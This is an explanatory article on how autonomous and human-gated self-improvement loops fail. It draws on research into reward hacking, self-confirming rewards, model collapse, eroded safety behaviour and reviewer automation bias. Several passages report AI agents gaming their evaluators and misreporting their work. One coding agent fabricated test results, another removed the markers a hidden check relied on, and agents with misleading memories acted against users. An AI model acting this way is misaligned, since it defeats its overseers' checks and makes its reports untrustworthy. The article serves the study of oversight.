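# How human-gated and fully autonomous learning loops fail

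## What is a learning loop, and where can a person stand in it?

A learning loop is a repeated cycle in which a system's experience changes the system, and the changed system then produces new experience. Examples include an email filter that retrains each night on the messages its users marked as junk, and an AI agent (a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks) that rewrites its own instructions after a run of errors. Each change is an update, and a gate is any step that an update must pass before it takes effect. At a human gate, a person decides whether the update passes. In an autonomous loop, the system generates, judges and applies its own updates without human review, though a fixed test may still serve as an automatic gate.

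### One turn of the loop

Banks use software to compare customers with sanctions lists, press reports and registers of politicians, and analysts look into the alerts. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a queue of such alerts under a rule that changes partway through. Each alert combines a name match with a chain of company ownership, and the system either flags it for an analyst or clears it. At first an alert deserves a flag when the match is of a listed type and the stake held through the first company in the chain reaches 25%. Then, in one version of the simulation, the supervisor reinterprets the rule so that the 25% applies to the effective stake, meaning the product of the stakes along the whole chain. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of another now has an effective stake of 20% and should pass, but the old software still raises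 a flag. One turn of the loop then runs like this:

1. Experience: the system handles a batch of 500 alerts and keeps a record of each.
2. Score: analysts review every flag, so false alarms come to light. They audit only 5% of the cleared alerts, so most missed cases stay out of sight. Whatever does the scoring is the evaluator; in other loops it may be a test suite, another AI model or a reward model (a model trained to predict ratings).
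3. Proposed update: the loop groups the visible errors by type and drafts small edits, such as a higher threshold or one fewer type of match that counts.
4. Acceptance: a fixed test runs each draft on stored past cases. The draft passes if it reduces the targeted kind of error by a statistically significant margin and spoils no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.
5. Deployment: the accepted draft replaces the current version. Before that happens, the software writes a log entry that identifies the old version and the new one.
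6. Monitoring: the next 500 alerts go through the changed system, and their results feed the next turn.
7. Rollback: if the edit turns out badly, staff write the earlier version back.

In one run, the loop first proposed to stop treating an official sanctions designation as a reason to flag. On the stored cases, this removed 287 false alarms and introduced 4, out of 4,561 alerts that deserved clearing, a net reduction of 6.2 percentage points. It would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong, so it failed the test. After 21 such failures, the loop moved on to a bigger kind of edit, replacing the ownership check itself. The fifth replacement computed the effective stake at the right threshold, cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and went live 1,000 alerts after the first draft.

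The simulation used no language model. A fixed rule replaced the agent, and a random search over a list of possible edits replaced whoever drafts them. The list contained the right edit from the start. The simulation illustrates clearly how the steps fit together, but it is weak evidence of how well a real agent would repair itself. Published systems also divide the cycle differently. *Regimes* (2026) describes a system with four phases (diagnose, author, gate, rotate to the next type of failure) that keeps a record of every rejected draft.

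### What an update can change

The bank's loop edited a check and its settings. Other loops reach further into the system. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, write the state of a self-improving robot after $k$ rounds as

$$S_k = (\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k).$$

In this notation, $\Theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. $H$ is the harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including instructions, tools, memory and connecting code. $\Phi$ is the procedure that drafts and selects updates, and $D$ is the store of past experience. A change is inherited if the procedure keeps it based on the evidence in $D$ and it outlasts the episode in which it arose, so that later versions start from it.

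How long a change lasts depends mostly on what it alters. The durations below for answers, weights adjusted in use and the harness follow *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a literature survey.

| What changes | In the alert screener | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The system rereads an alert and revises its verdict | Until that case ends |
| Weights, adjusted during use | The model adapts to the alerts at hand | About a session |
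| Harness: memory, instructions, tools, code | A new threshold or ownership check | Until a later edit overwrites it |
| Weights, changed in a training phase | A new model trained on reviewed alerts | As long as that model is in use |
| The improvement procedure | A new way to draft or test edits | Through every update that it goes on to shape |

An operator can restore an old set of weights as a whole, but nobody can split a weight update into separate named changes and undo just one. A harness edit is a difference between two texts, so an operator can undo one change and keep the rest. For this reason, Akhtyamov lets a bank's loop change only the harness. He concedes that such a loop cannot learn anything that instructions and ready-made checks cannot express.

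### Three degrees of closure

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves: its behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its evaluator (318) or AI research (139). The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. They also sorted the preprints by who validates an improvement, and call this the degree of loop closure.

In the least closed loops, a person reviews each change. One example is AskALCF, a support assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. Software diagnoses its poor answers and drafts corrections to the documentation, and staff must approve everything that reaches production. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) reports that no correction had yet been approved and deployed.

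In the middle class of loops, the signal for improvement is automatic (a program runs or crashes, a reward model returns a score), while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. This is usually called "human on the loop", the term *CARE* (2026) uses for the design of its customer-service system, which is in production. In a closed loop, no human reviews anything.

Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed falls in the middle class, and closed loops are rare in every category. This is probably true of published research, but it is their judgement rather than a count, because their table groups papers by what improves and gives no figure for each degree of closure. A single annotator classified the papers, partly with keyword rules, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second search were off topic. The larger gap is that AI companies choose what to publish, so the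 most automated practice is also the hardest to see from outside. Chen and colleagues are concerned only about closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluator, because they trace the failures they catalogue to the evaluator.

### Approving and watching

"Audit outcomes and control deployment" describes two different activities. Someone who controls deployment can hold an update back until they are satisfied with it, while someone who audits outcomes examines an update already in use. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the two by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no output, the person is a gate, and a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. If the process continues anyway but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is a switch. An older scale of automation puts "executes if the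 human approves" and "gives the human a limited time to veto" on neighbouring levels, as if the second were only slightly more automatic, but on Baum and Laux's account the person's role differs in kind between them.

They wrote about a system's decisions, but the test also applies to updates. Suppose the bank's reviewer is off sick. With a human gate, the old version keeps running and raising false alarms. With a watcher, the new version is already live, and if it is faulty, it will keep handling every alert until someone notices. As Baum and Laux point out, periodic review after the fact can only change later behaviour.

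It also matters whether the person oversees single outputs or the system itself. The bank's analysts decide what happens to each flagged alert but have no say over edits to the screener. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which leads to redesign or retraining. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both, and some of the confusion comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material.

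### Four places for a human gate

The earliest place a person can stand in the loop is at the training data, deciding which data the system learns from and how to label it. In active learning, the system repeatedly selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and an annotator labels them. Without those labels, the system learns nothing from the examples. Checking the data at this point doesn't show what the system will learn from it.

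A person can also step in on single actions while the system learns. Robotics researchers use "human-gated" in this narrower sense, after a 2019 method called HG-DAgger. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes these methods as ones in which a person supervises the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns from the corrections. In "robot-gated" methods, the robot asks for help instead. In some of those listed in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), it asks when the variance among candidate actions is high. By Baum and Laux's test, the supervisor in HG-DAgger is a switch despite the name, because the robot keeps moving unless someone intervenes. Results from that literature therefore don't transfer directly to loops in which a person approves updates.

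Most people picture a person approving each update before its release. At Argonne, for example, the account that drafts documentation changes cannot merge them, so the files' designated owners must do it. In Jiang and colleagues' system, people also step in earlier, when experts correct the software's diagnoses and write down why. Those corrections guide changes to the diagnostic rules.

Last, people can control the rule that defines success. In the bank simulation, the compliance department writes the supervisor's new interpretation as an executable rule, software relabels all the stored cases with it, and nobody needs to look at individual edits. Akhtyamov calls this supervised at the level of the rule and autonomous at the level of the harness. When he left the old labels in place, the automatic test rejected all 8,490 drafts, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because a correct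 repair counts as a mistake under the old rule. But if compliance encodes the new rule wrongly, the loop will optimise towards the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes take the objective as given, so a loop in which people control only the rule would count as closed in their scheme.

### Three intervals, and what makes a failure legible

We can compare loops by measuring three intervals: the time from a failure's start to its discovery (the detection delay), from its discovery to finding the cause, and from finding the cause to a working correction. We can measure these in days or in cases. A bank with few alerts may take months to reach 500 cases.

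OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives enough dates to trace detection, diagnosis and correction. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. Staff first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, though OpenAI says it may have started earlier. They found the cause only after a bigger jump with GPT-5.4, around March 2026. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had favoured answers with creatures in them. OpenAI then withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By that time GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit when it was released, so staff added an instruction to the company's coding tool to suppress it. Detection was fairly quick, but diagnosis took about four months and correction was still under way when the next model came out.

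A failure is legible when people can trace it to a particular cause, from the records they have, in time to act. The goblins were not legible in time for GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI eventually explained them well. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declined in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three separate changes. One was a lower default for reasoning effort, which the company introduced on March 4 and reversed on April 7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Staff made that change by hand, so no learning loop was at fault, and it still took 34 days to reverse. But the case shows that legibility depends on a discrete, dated change that someone can find and undo.

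Legibility can be measured, at least in part. Across 2,174 exchanges with users, Jiang and colleagues cut the share of failures that their software could not assign to any component from 41.4% to 14.2%. An assigned cause can still be wrong, but after the improvements the software's assignments matched those of a panel of three experts on 123 of 150 exchanges.

### Slow is not gated, and autonomous is not untested

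A human gate often slows a loop down, but it doesn't determine the loop's speed. A reviewer can approve an update in seconds, and a loop can be slow even when no person decides anything. After the Claude Code episode, InfoQ (2026) reports, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release. Comparisons of human and automatic updating often depend on an easily missed assumption about how long the human takes. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the human engineer delivers the correct repair 2,000 alerts after the rule changes because Akhtyamov set the delay at 2,000, and he notes that the comparison depends entirely on that number.

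A loop can still have checks when no person is in it. The bank's automatic test rejected 7,305 of 7,449 drafts. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own instructions and procedures. Each edit must hold up both on tasks the loop used and on tasks kept apart from it, at no more than 1.5 times the previous cost. The designers kept one human gate. If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, the software sets it aside until a person has reviewed it.

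## How do loops without a human gate fail?

A loop can raise its score by getting better at the task or by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. An automatic gate that checks only the score lets both through, so a sudden large gain deserves a person's attention. A loop can also fail without exploiting the evaluator, by losing good behaviour that nobody thought to score or by continuing to improve at a task that no longer matters.

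### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system scores well on the evaluator without doing what the evaluator's designers wanted to measure. The loop's input is a score that stands in for the real goal, and the loop reinforces whatever raises that score. An observer who watches only the score sees progress.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, the software picks an earlier agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The software runs the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. No human approves individual edits, and the agent's language model does not change.

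In a side experiment, the researchers used this loop to work on one fault. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log it reported six passing tests that had never run. To catch this, the researchers made the agent's code insert markers whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates a tool call copies the markers into its text, where a hidden check can find them. On each of three tasks, an agent earned up to one point for a log without invented results, and up to one more if every call to the model used a tool.

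After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting tool results from the output when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the checking code, but it happened here even though the code was hidden.

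The same design also appears to have produced real improvement. In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised the agent's score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real Python projects. A second run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The loop selected agents by these scores, so the rise alone proves little. Better evidence comes from testing each evolved agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. When run with a newer model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

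The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists successors such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the productivity of its whole line of descendants. That should reduce the influence of one lucky score, but it would presumably do little against a trick that inflates benchmark scores, because the descendants would inherit the trick.

A system can learn a hack without editing any code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models a memory of earlier cases, including the action taken and the feedback received, and then a new request. They ran 40 such tests across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models chose the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested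 deep breathing. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then deteriorated abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. A single rewarded mistake was apparently enough to cause the deterioration, though ten queries are too few to say much about its timing.

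A score can also mislead when nothing in the loop games it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a sequence of updates that all pass a flawless gate while the system gets worse. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. After $i$ updates, for $i \le n/2$,

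$$\text{measured score} = i, \qquad \text{true score} = n - i.$$

With ten tasks, five updates raise the measured score from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This is a mathematical construction, so nobody has observed this exact sequence in a working system. But losing correctness to gain speed is an ordinary tradeoff, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal it.

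Moser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible programs. They construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The program needs enough time to run the gate, so a time limit on candidates blocks it. The theorem is about the worst case, so good gates are still possible on narrower tasks.

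### Errors that the evaluator shares

In a self-confirming loop, the proposer and the evaluator make the same mistakes, often because they are the same model. The model learns from its own answers and its own judgments of them, which reinforces whatever answers it already tends to give, right or wrong.

Majority voting is the simplest version. The model answers a question many times, the software takes the commonest answer as correct, and every attempt that agrees with it earns a reward. Imagine 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. Assume that it answers often enough for the likelier answer always to win the vote, and that each update doubles the odds of the winning answer. If that answer had probability $p$, its new probability is

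$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

So 60% becomes 75%, then 86%, then 92%, on both groups of questions.

| Updates | Reward in the log | Right answers on the 70 | Right answers on the 30 | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, so anyone who tested the model would call the loop a success, even though it has done lasting damage on 30 of the questions. On the other 70, a simple vote among the original model's answers would already have been right, and the updates have only made single answers agree with that vote. On the 30 damaged questions, the original model gave the right answer four times in ten, and an outside check could have picked it out. After ten updates the right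 answer almost never appears, so a check can rarely pick it out.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general proposition that, under majority-vote rewards, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, even when that answer is wrong. The problem extends beyond voting. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis which found that using a model's own confidence as the reward over-rewards confident mistakes in particular. They also give the example of AI research agents, which have the same blind spots when reviewing their own papers as when writing them.

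### Collapse and loss of variety

The arithmetic above treats each question separately, which is why overall accuracy never falls. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so it can learn to give the same answer to everything. Its attempts then always agree, and it always gets the full reward.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with majority votes as its only reward. Each step used 16 problems and 32 attempts at each. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers and tested both versions on competition problems outside the training sets. At its peak, the self-trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the original. On two of the three training sets, it matched the model trained on true answers.

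On the third and hardest training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's, both rose sharply. By then the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer regardless of the question. A similar collapse occurred on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data.

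*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a smaller Qwen model answered 0 to quite different problems and received full reward each time. The model could evidently still solve these problems, because its working contained the correct results, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose for one solution, before the final line gave 0.

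Several changes kept the loop from collapsing, and all of them weaken the link between the current model and its own evaluator. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers once, from the original model, and trained against that fixed list. Training became stable and the results were about as good, so constantly updating the labels had added risk for little benefit. They also prevented the collapse over three passes by training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which worked about as well as training on the full set with true answers. They could identify the easy problems without knowing any answers, by measuring how strongly the model's attempts agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under plain majority voting for three other Qwen models, but stable voting accuracy under its own method, which compares answers to a question and to a reworded version of it.

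These remedies make collapse look avoidable, at least in mathematics with models of this size. It is less clear how much of the remaining gain comes from learning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled. It cites studies in which gains came from spurious rewards or from contamination, where the model had already seen the test material.

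A loop can lose variety even without a reward, when each new model trains on text that an earlier one wrote. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's outputs is a certain kind of sentence. If the next training set consists of 1,000 outputs, the chance that it contains none of these sentences is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that has never seen that kind of sentence is unlikely to produce it, so the loss tends to be permanent, and more rare cases drop out in later rounds. Average quality can look fine for a while, because common cases survive longest. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature*, which found that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose the rare cases first and then degenerate.

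Researchers disagree about how far this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues judge that a loop with no outside input does degrade, but that no practical system has to run that way. It is unclear how much outside input is enough, though one experiment they summarise suggests that a small amount can help a lot. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount that changed per round fell by 55%, mostly because they were rewording what they had already written. A single verification step in round three led them to make larger changes again. In self-play, where one copy of a model sets problems for another, the variety of problems can also shrink, because the problem-setter settles on the narrow range that earns a reward.

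### Safety behaviour lost along the way

A loop can also damage behaviour that its evaluator doesn't check. For example, a loop run on ordinary work, such as programming tasks, reinforces completing the tasks but not refusing harmful requests, so nothing in the loop preserves the habit of refusing.

Shao and colleagues measured models' safety before and after self-improvement. The first group of models had learned from programming or planning tasks that they generated themselves. All of them became less safe on tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests or behaves unsafely as an agent. To follow the decline, the researchers trained two Qwen models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually throughout. A computer-use agent that had trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

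The training material contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a person reviewing each item would probably have approved all of it. However, some of the models were base models, which have had little of the usual safety training, so they had less safety behavior to erode. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on human-written tasks. It shows that self-training can erode safety, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning on the same subjects would have eroded it as much.

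The effect can also occur without changing weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and summarize its experience in written strategies. When given those strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the strategies were about fixing bugs, they look even more harmless than a set of training examples.

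In another experiment, software spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps by which an agent solves programming exercises. The winning arrangement made three independent attempts and then picked the best. The agent's refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers found that the picking step favored the more detailed answer, which for a malicious request tends to be the more dangerous one. Probability alone may explain much of the drop. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the picking step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time. Attempts at the same request are surely correlated, so the match with the observed 5.6% is only suggestive. But if this explanation is right, rearranging an agent's steps can remove most refusals without changing how often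 the model itself refuses.

Their tool experiments less clearly show a loss of safety, because neither measured how the same agents behaved before they began to collect tools. In the first, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could build a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it on a second in which the archive might contain a malicious file path. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks were done unsafely, as judged by another AI model. In the other experiment, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. The results do show that agents write and accept insecure tools, which a loop would then store and reuse.

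Reward hacking can make a model's other behaviour worse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat on training tasks also became misaligned in ways unrelated to those tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If this is common, a hack that seems confined to one task, such as a coding model faking its test results, is also a warning about everything else the model does.

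An independent group has since replicated the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) introduces a simple open-source training environment that a model can cheat, with four or five separate training runs for each condition. Without countermeasures, cheating increased misalignment. Training in an environment that resisted cheating reduced misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly allow the cheating so that the model doesn't learn it as a forbidden act. Implanting a similar belief beforehand, by training the model on invented documents, failed to prevent the spread, even though the model's behaviour in tests suggested that it had absorbed the belief. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models or training. The replication is weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be in other companies' training, where environments are far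 more varied.

### Lock-in to the wrong objective

A loop can optimise for an outdated objective even when its evaluator is honest, its data is varied and its system is safe. The goal was right when someone set it, and the loop still reinforces progress towards it. An observer inside the organisation sees rising scores and a system that looks healthy.

In a small example of this, the simulated bank's test worked as designed but rejected the correct repair because its stored cases followed the old rule. A recommendation system that learns to maximise viewing time could have the same problem if the company decided to prioritise subscriptions instead and nobody changed the score.

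Chen and colleagues, who call this frame lock-in, concede that the evidence for it is scattered, and some of their examples fit only loosely. In one, agents in a physics simulation reached the right answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. That is a failure of understanding, and the objective may have been good. A better example is AI research agents that inherit records of earlier failed attempts. The records speed up their work, but can also keep a capable agent from trying any approach other than its predecessors'.

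A loop that could revise its own objective would be less exposed to lock-in, but it could always report success by redefining it, which would leave no fixed standard for detecting the other failures. Zhang and colleagues did not let the Darwin Gödel Machine change the procedure that selects agents, mainly to save computation, and this also kept the standard of comparison constant. When the objective is fixed, someone outside the loop has to decide when it should change.

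### What the loop's own records reveal

Chen and colleagues argue that self-confirming rewards, collapse and narrowing variety all show up in quantities that a loop already tracks, but that lock-in does not. The evidence supports them on collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the reward and the divergence from the original model jumped together just as accuracy fell. To someone watching only the reward, this would have looked like a breakthrough. Counting how many different final answers the model gave across unrelated questions would have revealed the collapse with almost no extra effort.

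Their claim seems too optimistic for a self-confirming loop that hasn't collapsed. In the worked example, agreement climbs from 60% to 92% both on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. An engineer could see from the design that the reward depends on agreement, but couldn't tell from the log which confident answers are false. Identifying them requires some correct answers from outside the loop, though perhaps not many. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, was enough to identify when to stop training. Such a sample protects against a general decline, but in the worked example it would have shown accuracy rising at every update. Only a breakdown by question would have revealed the 30 that were getting worse.

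Some reward hacks are easier to detect than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every version of its code, so anyone who read the change could see that the markers were missing, even though a comment in the new code described it as a switch to a structured format. A hack that a model learns in its weights can't be found by reading code. A loop whose evaluator covers only coding has no record of refusals, so its log would look the same whether safety was stable or falling. Someone has to add a separate safety test and run it often, since the decline was gradual in the self-trained models and abrupt in the customer-service agent. The test also has to cover the right contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

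## How do loops with a human gate fail?

A person who approves updates might notice when a loop loses a behaviour that no test covers. But the gate is only as good as that person's judgment. Reviewers may accept whatever the system recommends, have too many updates to read, or face a system that has learned to please them. A decision-maker can also override good evidence, and late approval can keep an outdated system in use.

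Most experiments on this subject test people who receive AI advice on single cases, such as a mammogram, rather than people who approve updates. In both situations a person decides whether to accept what a system proposes, but an update affects every later case and its consequences are harder to foresee. The experiments are therefore a good guide to how human gates fail, but not to the error rate of any particular gate.

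### Accepting what the system recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, known from aviation and monitoring work. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. A reviewer of updates makes the first mistake by checking only what the test report mentions, and the second by approving a faulty draft because the software recommends it.

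Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

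A poster, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), pools five studies and reports an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). Its abstract does not say what the ratio compares. For the inexperienced mammogram readers, dividing the odds of a correct rating when the suggestion was right by the odds when it was wrong gives about 15.9, close to the poster's ratio of 15.57 for that group. If the pooled figure uses the same comparison, it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

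To measure the harm done by wrong AI suggestions, researchers need to know how often people would have made the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software generated a wrong suggestion that physicians could not see, they gave the matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one. Even so, much of the agreement arose without any influence from the AI, presumably because some cases mislead both people and software. A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the system adds little protection, even if they are sceptical of its suggestions.

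Other studies found smaller effects than the mammography experiment. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback on X-ray images. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments by pathology experts, who abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 (about 7%) and a wrong judgement for correct advice in 29.

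The choice of participants explains part of the spread. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy West Point were also less likely than the general public to follow wrong advice.

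*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident about them. Paying them for accuracy made them say "I don't know" somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. This matters for human gates because a reviewer's "I don't know" is a good reason to hold back an update.

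### Too many reviews

Even a careful reviewer has limited time. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer can finish an average of $\mu$ reviews a day, and updates arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ a day. Review times also vary at random. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$, the average time that an update spends waiting and under review is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

For a reviewer with capacity for 10 reviews a day, this gives:

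| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

At 10 or more arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit. Delay rises steeply because a reviewer with little spare time takes long to clear the backlog from one busy morning.

The same formula explains why reviewers shorten their reviews. Ten reviews in an eight-hour day allow 48 minutes each. Cutting each review to 40 minutes raises capacity to 12 a day and, with 9.5 updates arriving daily, reduces the average time from 2 days to 0.4. Everyone waiting notices the shorter delay at once, but a fault the reviewer missed may take months to surface.

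*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a software company, based on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which a colleague normally reviews before it merges into the main version. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. This was ordinary software development, not a learning loop, but it had the same kind of gate. AI tools came to write most of the changes, and people were supposed to check them.

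Output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention, and they handled most of the extra load by approving without comment.

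He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though by their count it fell from 91% to 85%. They point out that it is a poor measure of quality, because good code and a lenient gate both produce a high merge rate. Reverts, in which staff undo a merged change, are better evidence. If thinner review had let in many more serious faults, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

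These results are evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they do not establish that review was as good as before. Developers can only revert faults they notice, and they seldom revert code that is merely hard to maintain. Growing volume also dilutes the revert rate. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The lost reviews may also never have caught many faults, in which case dropping them did little harm. The study cannot distinguish this from damage that has yet to appear.

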